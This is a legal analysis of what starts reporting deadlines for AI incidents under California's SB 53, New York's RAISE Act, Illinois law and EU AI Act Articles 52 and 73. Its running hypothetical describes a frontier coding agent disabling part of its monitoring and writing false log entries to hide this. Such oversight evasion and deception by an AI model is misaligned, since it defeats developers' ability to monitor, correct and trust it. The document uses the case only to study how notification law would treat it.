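# What starts the clock in AI notification laws: occurrence, awareness, reasonable belief or determination

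## The moments at which a reporting deadline can begin

Incident notification laws require an organisation to tell a public authority, within a fixed time, that something has gone wrong. Such laws cover hospitals, handlers of hazardous chemicals, financial firms and defence contractors. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has also covered developers of the most powerful AI models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. *United States*, Tam's survey of American frontier AI rules, finds several bipartisan proposals in Congress, some with mandatory incident reporting, but none has become law.

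A report's deadline depends on the reporting period, such as 72 hours or 15 days, and on the trigger, which starts that period. Depending on the statute's wording, the trigger may be the event itself, the developer's knowledge of the event, or a decision the developer makes about it, and these can occur weeks apart.

### Who has to notify whom

The three state laws place the duty on a frontier developer, which is a developer that trains a foundation model (a general-purpose model adaptable to many tasks) with more than 10^26 computing operations. What it has to report is a critical safety incident. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill that became the Illinois law, that term covers four kinds of event:

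- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

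Nobody has to be hurt for an event of the deceptive kind to count, which makes it the hardest to date and to recognise.

In California the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. In New York it goes to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, named in the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In Illinois it goes to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to make comparable reports to the European Commission's AI Office.

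The state laws also give a developer only 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority after it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In New York, this warning does not replace the ordinary report to DIGIT, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports.

Governments want these reports because they cannot easily find the information themselves, and may not know about an incident until the developer reports it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the California law, Singer and colleagues (2026) expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve, and observe that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise.

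### From the event to the report

An invented case shows the moments that matter. A developer runs a frontier model as a coding agent on its own systems.

1. **The event occurs.** On day 0 the agent switches off part of the monitoring and writes false log entries to hide the fact.
2. **A first signal appears.** On day 4 an automated alert flags an inconsistency in the logs.
3. **Someone suspects.** An engineer looks at the alert and doubts that a storage fault explains it.
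4. **The facts support a reasonable belief.** By day 9 the engineer has recovered the agent's commands, false entries included. A reasonable person with this material would conclude that a critical safety incident has occurred.
5. **An investigation confirms.** A security team rules out the remaining explanations, such as a human intruder using the agent's credentials.
6. **The organisation decides that the event meets the legal definition.** On day 30 a committee of lawyers and safety staff reaches that conclusion.
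7. **The developer sends the report.**

Incidents won't always follow this order. In an explosion, the first four moments occur within a minute. The first signal can also come from outside the company. The three state laws let members of the public report incidents directly to an authority, so the authority may receive a tip about an event before the developer has looked into it.

### Four triggers

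**Occurrence** is the moment the event happens, whether or not anyone knows of it. Legislators use it mostly where the event is obvious. An amusement-ride statute on FindLaw, for example, gives the operator 24 hours from an incident to submit a written accident report. The incidents it lists include a patron falling from a moving ride. The operator will usually know about a fall within seconds, so starting the clock at the fall rather than at the operator's knowledge makes little practical difference.

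**Awareness** is the moment the organisation counts as knowing of the event. "Discovery", "detection" and "learning" are close variants, which a law may or may not define. California's frontier AI law sets a deadline of 15 days from discovery. Public.Law's *CA Health & Safety Code Section 25510* requires a business that handles hazardous material to report a release immediately upon discovery. A hospital statute on CounselStack allows five days after the hospital detects an adverse event, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. Mondaq lists several deadlines that one cyber incident can trigger at once, including 72 hours from discovery for US defence contractors.

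Awareness is the least settled of the four triggers on the timeline. It could mean the alert on day 4, the engineer's suspicion, the recovered commands on day 9 or the confirmed finding later. European data protection law counts its 72-hour deadline from awareness, and regulators have had to work out which of these moments qualifies.

**Reasonable belief** is the moment the organisation has facts that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the event has occurred. Illinois starts the deadline at this moment, and New York's statute uses it as one of two triggers. It comes before confirmation. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the standard as meant to make developers act even without confirmed harm. In the invented case, the organisation reaches this point on day 9.

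**Determination** comes latest, here on day 30. It is the organisation's own decision that the event has occurred or meets the legal definition. New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms counts 72 hours from this decision. Pillsbury's *Incident Response and Notification Checklist* notes that the determination typically involves legal guidance based on forensic facts, so forensic specialists and lawyers do their work before the period starts. Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally* advises companies to record when they made the determination, since the deadline runs from then. The advice is sensible, but it means that the main evidence of when the period began may be the reporting company's own record. The SEC, the American securities regulator, also counts its four business days from a company's determination that a cyber incident is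 material.

Occurrence is the one moment the developer cannot change, but a deadline counted from it could pass before anyone knew there was something to report. A 72-hour deadline starting on day 0 would end on day 3, a day before the alert. A developer with decent monitoring would then break the law without having done anything wrong.

Developers want time to investigate because most first signals turn out to be harmless, and because a phrase such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" takes some judgement to apply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) argued that the notification triggers in proposed changes to New York's financial cybersecurity rule were likely to be unworkable and would lead to overreporting, and it asked for a materiality threshold. Overreporting is a fair concern for an authority with few staff, but less so where a developer can correct its first report. The three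 state laws allow amended reports when new information turns up.

### What the developer knew, and what the facts supported

How much control a developer has over its own trigger depends on two distinctions that lawyers draw well beyond AI.

An organisation has *actual knowledge* of what it in fact knows, and *constructive knowledge* of what the law treats it as knowing because reasonable diligence would have revealed it. Suppose the alert of day 4 sat in a queue until the engineer opened it on day 8, and recovering the commands then took a day. The developer had actual knowledge of the decisive facts on day 9. If constructive knowledge counts, an authority can argue that a diligent developer would have read the alert the day it arrived and had the same facts on day 5. A developer with no monitoring would never have received the alert, so the law could treat it as knowing only if constructive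 knowledge counts.

The other distinction is between *subjective* and *objective* tests. A subjective test starts the clock when the developer itself concludes that an incident occurred, while an objective test starts it when the facts would lead a reasonable person to that conclusion, whatever the developer believes. Suppose that on day 9 the engineer's manager reads the commands and sincerely takes them for a software bug. Under a subjective test, the clock has not started, because nobody at the company has concluded that an incident occurred. Under an objective test, it has started if a reasonable person would have seen more than a bug, but not if a reasonable person would have made the same mistake.

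A single trigger can combine these two distinctions. The Illinois wording is "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* shows that the signed law kept it. "Learning" seems to require that the facts actually reached the developer, and "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" subjects those facts to an objective test. On that reading, the trigger falls on day 9, later than the day 5 of constructive knowledge and much earlier than the committee's day 30. The reading is tentative because the definitions in the Illinois bill cover neither "learning" nor "reasonable belief".

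Constructive knowledge can hardly be combined with a trigger that depends only on the developer's own determination, because a developer cannot draw a conclusion from facts it never saw. On its wording alone, such a trigger therefore does not cover a developer that failed to look, so another duty has to cover that case.

### Adding up the delay

The longest delay that a rule permits between the event and the report is a simple sum:

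**total delay = (trigger − occurrence) + reporting period**

The statute fixes only the second term. The first depends on the trigger word, on how well the developer monitors its models, and on how quickly it investigates and decides. Applied to the invented case, with discovery taken to mean the recovered commands of day 9, the sum gives these results:

| Trigger | Day of trigger | Reporting period | Last day to report |
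|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 0 | 72 hours | 3 |
| Reasonable belief | 9 | 72 hours | 12 |
| Discovery | 9 | 15 days | 24 |
| Determination | 30 | 72 hours | 33 |

A shorter reporting period ends later than a longer one if its trigger comes later by more than the difference between the two periods. If discovery falls on day 9 and determination on day 30, the 15-day deadline from discovery is day 24 and the 72-hour deadline from determination is day 33. The two periods differ by 12 days, so both deadlines would fall on day 24 if the committee decided on day 21. Each further day of deliberation makes the 72-hour deadline one day later.

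The discovery row is the least certain in the table because "discovery" is undefined. The 15 days would end on day 19 if discovery meant the automated alert, and on day 45 if it meant the committee's decision. That 26-day difference is more than twice the 12-day difference between a 72-hour period and a 15-day one.

A legislator can cap the first term with an outer limit, a second deadline that runs from an earlier moment and applies even if the main trigger has not occurred. If the determination rule also required a report within 14 days of the first signal, the developer would have to report by day 18, regardless of the committee's progress. The incident-reporting provisions of the three state laws contain no such limit. They require, or provide for, the report to include the date of the incident, so an authority can calculate the total delay afterwards. But they do not list the date on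 which the developer learned of the incident, and without that date the authority cannot tell whether the developer was slow to detect the incident or slow to decide about it.

Public comparisons of the state laws have mostly been about the length of the deadline. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, describes New York's incident reporting as faster than California's (72 hours rather than 15 days), and The Paypers makes the same comparison. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that the 72-hour deadline was among the most contentious points in New York's negotiations.

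Accounts differ on when those 72 hours begin. In the governor's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they run from a determination. In CIO Dive's account, they run from learning that an incident occurred, and Gluck's summary mentions only reasonable belief. The statute itself, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), contains both determination and reasonable belief. In the invented case, the report would be due by day 33 according to the signing memo and by day 12 according to Gluck's summary. California's deadline is day 24, so New York's is earlier only if reasonable belief is enough to start the period.

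## What the California, New York and Illinois laws say

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, so an event that counts in one state should count in all three. However, they start the reporting period at different moments. The table takes its wording from California's statute on Counsel Stack, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the engrossed bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website.

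| State | Reporting period | What starts it | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | "discovering the critical safety incident" | January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred | beginning of 2027 |

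Until 2027, California's deadline is the only one of the three in force. The Illinois bill postpones some other duties to 2028, including publishing a safety framework and hiring an outside auditor. Its incident-reporting section has no separate start date, so that duty should begin when the law takes effect.

Every frontier developer has to report, but the penalty sections in New York and Illinois cover only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Those sections set no fine for a smaller developer that reports late. For a large developer, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one, depending on severity. Neither state sets a daily amount for a late incident report, although both charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a separate statement of ownership and contacts. A court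 could still treat a long delay as more severe than a short one.

### How New York came to have two triggers

The forerunner of these state laws was SB 1047, a much broader bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required outside audits and a means of shutting down a dangerous model, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill. In the passages of the veto message that the committee quotes, Newsom objects mainly to the choice of models covered and says nothing against incident reporting.

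The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 already had two triggers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a developer had 72 hours from "learning of the safety incident" or from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The first trigger covers a developer that knows what has happened, perhaps because an employee has reported it, while the second covers a developer that has the relevant facts but hasn't drawn the conclusion or is avoiding it.

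In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul sent back a version that replaced the whole bill with language close to SB 53, according to people who had seen the document and spoke to Axios for *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). If her draft also copied California's reporting clause, it would have allowed 15 days from discovery. By the time she signed the bill on December 19, she and the legislature had agreed on 72 hours. In her signing memo, she counted the 72 hours only from the developer's determination.

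When the bill was signed, its sponsors described the agreement differently from the governor. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers have to report "any time they reasonably believe a safety incident has occurred". The amendment that put the agreement into law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains both this trigger and the one in the governor's account.

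None of these documents gives a reason for the pairing, or for replacing "learning of" with "a determination". In the amendment's findings, the legislature calls timely reporting "essential" so that authorities hear promptly of ongoing and emerging risks, which explains a short deadline better than it explains two starting points. The model may have been a cybersecurity rule from the Department of Financial Services, the new office's parent. That rule, as quoted by Bloomberg Tax, requires notice "as soon as possible" and no later than 72 hours "after determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred". The signing memo closely resembles it, though this could be a coincidence. The RAISE Act does not include "as soon as possible", so a developer that has made a determination can use the full 72 hours.

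The original RAISE Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which Counsel Stack's *§ 1424* (2026) gives as March 19, 2026. On March 27, Hochul signed the amendment that moved the date to January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If those dates are right, the June 2025 text, with its "learning" triggers and a maximum penalty of $10 million for a first violation, was in force for eight days.

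The Illinois trigger matches the reasonable-belief clause of New York's June 2025 bill and leaves out determination, so a developer in Illinois can't argue that its deadline waits for a committee's decision. The list of what a report must contain also matches the New York bill, while the definition of an incident matches California's.

### Which New York trigger governs

New York's statute joins its reasonable-belief and determination clauses with only the word "or". In the hypothetical case, the report is due on day 12 if the 72 hours run from reasonable belief and on day 33 if they run from the committee's determination.

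A developer that wants day 33 has a respectable argument from grammar. Read literally, a duty to report within one period or within another can be met by satisfying either, just as a customer who may pay within 30 days of the invoice or within 30 days of delivery can wait for the later deadline. The developer could add that the drafters knew how to choose the earlier of two dates. Elsewhere in the same amendment, large frontier developers have to renew their ownership statement every two years, or after certain changes, "whichever occurs earlier", but the incident clause has no such phrase.

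Under this argument, the reasonable-belief clause would bind only a developer that had given up on making a determination, and nobody outside the company could tell when that had happened. Suppose it is day 13 and DIGIT, the state office that receives the reports, has received nothing. The office can't call the report late, because the developer may still make a determination, which would give it another 72 hours. The same is true on day 50 and day 100, since a developer that never reaches a determination can always say that it expects to reach one. Letting the later moment govern has the same result as letting the developer choose, because a developer that wants time will choose the later moment.

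Courts generally try to avoid a reading that leaves part of a statute with nothing to do, and this one comes very close.

If the earlier moment governs, the reasonable-belief clause works as its words suggest, but the determination clause may add little. A company that determines that an incident occurred will nearly always have already had enough facts for a reasonable belief, so the determination will rarely come first. It could come first if, for example, an outside researcher sent a tip on day 5 and a cautious developer immediately decided, on thin evidence, to treat the event as a critical safety incident. The 72 hours from that determination would end on day 8, four days before the deadline based on reasonable belief.

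The determination clause is also easier to enforce. A dated decision in a company's minutes shows the latest date the period could have begun, so an authority that has the minutes doesn't need to argue about what a reasonable person would have concluded from the logs.

The determination clause might also allow someone other than the developer to start the period. The reasonable-belief clause refers to "the frontier developer learning" certain facts, but the determination clause doesn't name who decides, so a determination by DIGIT itself or an outside auditor might count. This argument is weak, since the governor's memo plainly has developers making the determination, but the final text leaves the question open.

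On balance, the better reading is that the clock starts at the earlier moment. That reading gives both clauses some effect, fits the legislature's stated wish for prompt reports, and matches the sponsors' description. The absence of the phrase "whichever occurs earlier" weakens it, and a court might hesitate to fine a developer for following the other reading, since the words allow it. Wiley quotes both triggers without choosing between them.

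DIGIT could settle which date controls with a one-sentence rule, since the amendment authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". Until it does, a developer that reports within 72 hours of the earliest trigger meets the deadline under every reading, and it can correct the report afterwards.

### "Discovering" in California

California's clock starts when a developer "discovers" an incident, but SB 53 does not define "discover." The reporting section on Counsel Stack uses the verb with three different objects, and comparing them helps somewhat in interpreting it. A developer has 15 days from discovering *the incident*, or 24 hours if it discovers *that the incident poses an imminent risk*. It may also file an amended report if it discovers *information about the incident* after its initial report.

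The provision on amended reports suggests that the clock starts early. It assumes that a developer can keep learning about an incident after discovering and reporting it, so discovery can't mean the end of the investigation.

The state's reporting form has to include "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident", which a developer can't give until it has worked out that the event does qualify. This points towards a later start, but the requirement seems to apply to the filing rather than to the start of the period. A developer can reasonably use the 15 days to work out the reasons.

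The Assembly committee's analysis of the bill is inconsistent about when the 15 days start. In the synopsis, the committee wrote that developers must report "within 15 days of the incident", which would be an occurrence trigger. In its list of the bill's provisions and again in its comments, it wrote that the 15 days run from discovering the incident. In the invented case, the deadline would fall on day 15 if counted from the incident, and on day 24 if counted from the recovery of the commands on day 9. The statute's text prevails over a summary, and the synopsis is best read as loose drafting. The mistake is easy to make when thinking of an explosion or a death, which is usually discovered almost immediately, but an incident in which a model hides its actions can go undiscovered for weeks.

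Cal OES receives the reports, but its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* gives no guidance on when the 15 days begin. The page links to a portal and lists what developers and members of the public can submit through it. The law's reporting section doesn't give the agency a general power to make rules about the deadline. The only regulations it mentions are those designating a federal reporting rule as an acceptable substitute.

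All three states allow developers to comply by following a designated federal rule if its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. This could change the trigger, because the developer would then have to meet the federal deadline, counted from the moment the federal rule specified. Suppose Congress enacted a 72-hour deadline running from determination. It would look stricter than California's 15 days, but in the invented case the report would be due on day 33 rather than day 24. An agency deciding on equivalence would have to compare the triggers as well as the periods.

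### The decision hidden in the definition

In California, the clock starts when a developer discovers a *critical safety incident*, which is a legal category. A developer can find stolen files, a dead patient or a falsified log without yet knowing whether the finding falls into that category. How much judgement it takes to decide depends on the kind of incident.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | What the developer has to judge |
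|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | Whether the breach led to the injury |
| Materialised catastrophic risk | Harm resulting from that risk | Whether the model contributed materially |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Whether control was lost, and whether that caused the injury |
| Deception of the developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None | Whether the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

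A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form.

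For the kinds of critical safety incident that require harm, the definition can delay a report far longer than the choice of trigger can. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on March 1 and the developer finds out on March 3. In June somebody uses the stolen model in an attack that injures several people, and in July the developer connects the attack to the theft. Under the present laws the theft alone is not a critical safety incident, so the incident doesn't occur until June. California's 15 days begin in July at the earliest, if discovery includes learning of the injury and its cause. A deadline counted from occurrence would still not start until June.

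Earlier drafts would have treated the theft differently. New York's June 2025 bill counted theft or escape of weights as a safety incident, even if no one was injured, if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill applied the same test to unauthorised use of a model, to a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and to a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. California also narrowed its categories, restricting some to events that "actually result in harm". The Assembly committee lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, making it one of the few drafting changes in the three laws with a stated reason.

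Requiring harm makes an incident easier to recognise. A company may argue for months about whether a theft of model weights increased the risk of a catastrophe, but less about whether a person was injured. Causation can still be hard to establish, particularly when the injury happens far from the developer's systems. But under a harm requirement, authorities hear about the theft only after somebody has used the weights to hurt people.

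Deception is the only remaining category in which a warning sign counts by itself, and it requires the most judgement. In the invented case, the agent's recovered commands show on day 9 that the model used deception against its developer to defeat monitoring, and that it did so during ordinary work rather than in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Those are questions of fact, but deciding whether the behaviour took place "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" requires judgement.

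To answer that, someone has to judge whether an event with more than 50 casualties, or $1 billion in damage, is now materially more likely. None of the three laws provides a method for judging this or a baseline for measuring the increase. An engineer could argue that one agent hiding a gap in one internal log is very weak evidence about the risk of mass casualties. A colleague could reply that the definition names evading the developer's control as one of three routes to catastrophe, and that the agent has just shown it can do this. Both positions are reasonable, so the company will refer the question to a committee.

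SB 53's awareness trigger can work like a determination trigger. Suppose a California developer discovers falsified logs on day 9, but its committee doesn't conclude until day 30 that the risk had materially increased. The developer can argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only on day 30, which would make its report due on day 45. The better reading is that people discover something when they find it, even if they haven't yet decided what to call it. But the developer's argument has force because SB 53 refers to discovering "the critical safety incident" rather than the facts that make it one.

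New York's reasonable-belief clause and the Illinois trigger reduce this problem but don't remove it. The belief must still be that a critical safety incident has occurred, so the increase in risk still matters. But the start of the period no longer depends on when the company makes its decision. If the recovered commands would have convinced a reasonable person on day 9, the period has begun by then, even if a committee doesn't meet until day 30. An authority will have trouble showing this if reasonable people would have disagreed on day 9.

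A developer's own published procedures may also limit how long it can deliberate. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. In New York and Illinois, failing to comply with that framework is itself a violation. A company that promised to classify suspected incidents within five days would therefore be in breach if it took three weeks, regardless of when its report was due. But none of the three laws requires a framework to specify a number of days.

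### The 24-hour warning

All three laws also require a developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering that a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger. In California and New York, the developer must still file the ordinary report. California's Assembly committee explained that a developer that had alerted law enforcement would still have 15 days to report to the Office of Emergency Services.

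The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be some time after it discovers the incident. Summaries tend to lose this distinction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the duty falls on a developer that discovers an incident "posing an imminent risk", which could suggest that discovering the incident is enough. If a developer finds an incident on Monday and realises on Thursday that lives are in immediate danger, its deadline under the statutory wording is Friday, but the summary could be read as setting it on Tuesday.

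The definition of a critical safety incident limits the duty more seriously. A developer must give the warning only when such an incident poses an imminent risk, and, except in the deception category, an event counts as an incident only if some harm has already happened. The duty therefore seems not to cover the Assembly committee's own example, in which a developer detects that its model helped to develop a bioweapon and must notify law enforcement immediately. A bioweapon causes no harm until someone uses it, and a model that answered a user's questions has not necessarily deceived its developer. A responsible company would call the police anyway, and other laws may require it to.

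In New York and Illinois, the urgent warning could be due later than the ordinary report. The clock for the ordinary report starts once the developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but the clock for the urgent warning starts when the developer "discovers" the danger. Courts often presume that legislators who use different words in the same section mean different things. If so, discovery could require the developer to have actually recognised the risk. Suppose a developer's engineers have facts on Monday from which any reasonable person would infer both an incident and an imminent danger to life, but its managers sincerely fail to see the danger until Friday. The ordinary report would be due on Thursday and the urgent warning on Saturday.

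## What the EU AI Act and its code of practice say

Unlike the three state laws, the EU's AI Act counts one deadline from occurrence, for a fact about a model rather than an accident. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy as amended to July 2026, requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to notify the Commission when the model has high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

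The provider must notify without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The model then normally counts as one with systemic risk, which brings further duties, including reporting serious incidents.

### Notifying before the threshold

Like New York's statute, Article 52 joins two starting points with "or" and doesn't specify whether the earlier or later one applies. Here the wording suggests the earlier one. Knowledge that the requirement will be met comes before it is met, so if the later one applied, the words "becomes known that it will be met" would have no effect.

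Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, if it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold. Providers plan large training runs and reserve the hardware beforehand, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, they should notify within two weeks.

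The guidelines give two ways to make the estimate. One multiplies the number of chips by the duration of use in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed actually used. The other, for many large language models, multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from) and by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the second method gives 1.8 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

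Under the first method, the clock can start well before training passes the threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a company plans to run 10,000 chips for 90 days from March 1, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, at 40% utilisation. The total is about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, and training will pass 10^25 on March 30. If the company finishes its estimate on February 1, the notification is due on February 15, two weeks before training begins. If the clock started only when training passed the threshold, the notification would be due on April 13.

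The company might gain a little time by putting off the estimate, since the guidelines say only that it should come before the run. But their test is what the provider can reasonably foresee, and a company that has reserved 10,000 chips for three months can foresee the result whether or not anyone has calculated it. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, contains a proposal to tie notification to the point when a company commits resources to pre-training. That point would be easier to date, because a commitment of that size is usually recorded in a contract or a budget decision.

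"Reasonably foresee" is broader than the Act's "becomes known", and a provider could object that the Commission has replaced actual knowledge with constructive knowledge. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission's reading has good support in the Act's text. According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), providers "are able to know" before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

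The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a company that expects to use 8 × 10^24 operations could actually use 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. A company with an estimate this close to the threshold must keep tracking its actual and expected compute through training and the rest of the model's life. If it later plans extra fine-tuning that will take the total over the threshold, the two weeks start when it can foresee crossing it.

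The date also depends on which compute counts toward the total. Providers must include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they discarded. They can leave out compute used for safety evaluations and for failed experiments that only informed the researchers.

A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can itself designate the model. The provider's other duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so missing the deadline doesn't postpone them.

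### Where counting from occurrence works

Compute suits this kind of deadline because the provider buys, schedules and meters it. Training a model of that size is deliberate, and the provider can tell from its own records roughly when the total passed 10^25 floating-point operations.

The date a model reached a capability is much harder to establish. A model acquires an ability at some point during training, and people find out when they test for it, sometimes months after release. The legal standard also changes, because "the most advanced models" are different models each year and the European Commission does not treat the phrase as a fixed level. A provider could only say when its model first met the standard if it knew how capable its own model and everyone else's were on that day.

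Under the guidelines, only compute thresholds oblige a provider to notify, unless the Commission adopts other criteria. Companies that modify somebody else's model have a separate threshold. In both cases the duties run from occurrence, when the threshold is met. A model that is unusually capable for its compute comes under the systemic-risk rules if the Commission designates it. Designation is a judgement, and the provider's duties then run from notice, when it learns of the decision.

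An accident may have a perfectly definite date, but the developer may not learn of it for weeks.

There is nevertheless a serious case for counting incident deadlines from occurrence. An authority could show that a report was late without proving what anyone at the company knew. The company couldn't gain time by deliberating or leaving alerts unread, and poor monitoring wouldn't excuse a late report. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody notices for a month, the thieves have still had the weights for a month. Companies also decide how much to spend on detection, and a deadline that runs regardless of what they know gives them a reason to spend more.

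One objection is that a fine could unfairly punish a company for bad luck, since even a company with good monitoring will miss some incidents for a while, particularly when a model hides its actions.

A deadline that runs from occurrence would also give some companies a reason not to report, which might be worse than the unfairness. If the deadline is 15 days and a company finds an incident on day 20, it is already in breach, and reporting the incident would reveal that. Companies would be most tempted to keep quiet about the incidents that had gone unnoticed longest, which are often the ones an authority most needs to know about.

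A legislator could add a defence for companies that took reasonable care to detect incidents. But the authority would then have to argue about what a careful company would have found, and an occurrence trigger would lose most of the simplicity that made it attractive. The objection to it seems decisive for accidents, but has little force against Article 52, where the provider causes the event and can anticipate it.

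### Article 73: a causal link and an outer limit

The EU's deadlines for reporting accidents depend on what the provider knows. The European Commission's *Article 73* covers serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, which include those for sensitive uses such as ranking emergency calls. The report is due immediately after the provider "has established a causal link" between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. A second deadline runs from awareness of the incident, even if the provider has established neither.

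| Kind of serious incident | Report immediately once | Outer limit, from awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Most incidents, such as serious harm to health | The provider has established a causal link or its reasonable likelihood | 15 days |
| Death of a person | The provider or deployer has established a causal relationship or suspects one | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No causal finding specified | 2 days |

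A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

Suppose an AI system ranks an emergency call too low, and on day 0 a stroke patient suffers lasting harm while waiting for an ambulance. The ambulance service, the deployer, learns of the harm and the low ranking on day 2 and tells the provider on day 6. If the provider's engineers conclude on day 10 that the ranking probably caused the delay, the report is due that day. If they still haven't reached a conclusion on day 20, the provider has until day 21, 15 days after the ambulance service told it.

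The first trigger resembles a determination, because the provider has to reach a conclusion. New York's determination clause, read on its own, could let a developer deliberate indefinitely. Under Article 73, deliberating gives the provider in this example at most 11 extra days. The state laws have no such outer limit, although some financial rules do.

As a side effect of this design, a provider that investigates quickly has to report on day 10, while a slower one can wait until day 21. Article 73 reduces the advantage of being slow by letting a provider send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. It also places the main investigation, including a risk assessment and corrective action, after the report, so a provider can't say that it needs to finish investigating before it reports.

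If the patient dies, suspicion is enough to trigger the duty to report. A provider that suspects the ranking when the ambulance service calls on day 6 has to report that day, and the outer limit is day 16.

All these limits could fall four days earlier, because Article 73 counts them from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, and it does not specify when the deployer's awareness applies. If the ambulance service's knowledge on day 2 starts the provider's clock, the ordinary limit is day 17 rather than day 21, and the limit for a death is day 12 rather than day 16.

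### What a provider must be aware of

Article 73 doesn't define "becomes aware", and the definition of a serious incident makes the phrase harder to apply. An event qualifies only if an incident or malfunction of the AI system led, directly or indirectly, to the harm. On a strict reading, a provider therefore isn't aware of a serious incident until it knows that its system led to the harm.

That reading would make the 15-day outer limit pointless, because a provider that knows its system led to the harm has already established the causal link and must report immediately. The limit has an effect only if awareness can come before the provider has established that link.

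It is less clear how much earlier a provider becomes aware. A provider that reads about a patient's injury in a newspaper, without knowing that anyone was using its system, can hardly count as aware of an incident with that system. By day 6 of the example, the provider knows that the patient was harmed, that its system ranked the call and that the ranking looks wrong. That should be enough to count as awareness, even though the ambulance might have arrived late anyway.

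The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these reporting duties by August 2, 2025. The Commission missed that date and published a draft for consultation on September 26 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Later that year, the Commission's proposal to amend the Act (available from the Council of the European Union) still listed the guidance as under preparation.

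The Commission doesn't seem to have published a final version. Its web page for Article 52 links to the guidelines on general-purpose models, but its page for Article 73 doesn't link to any guidance.

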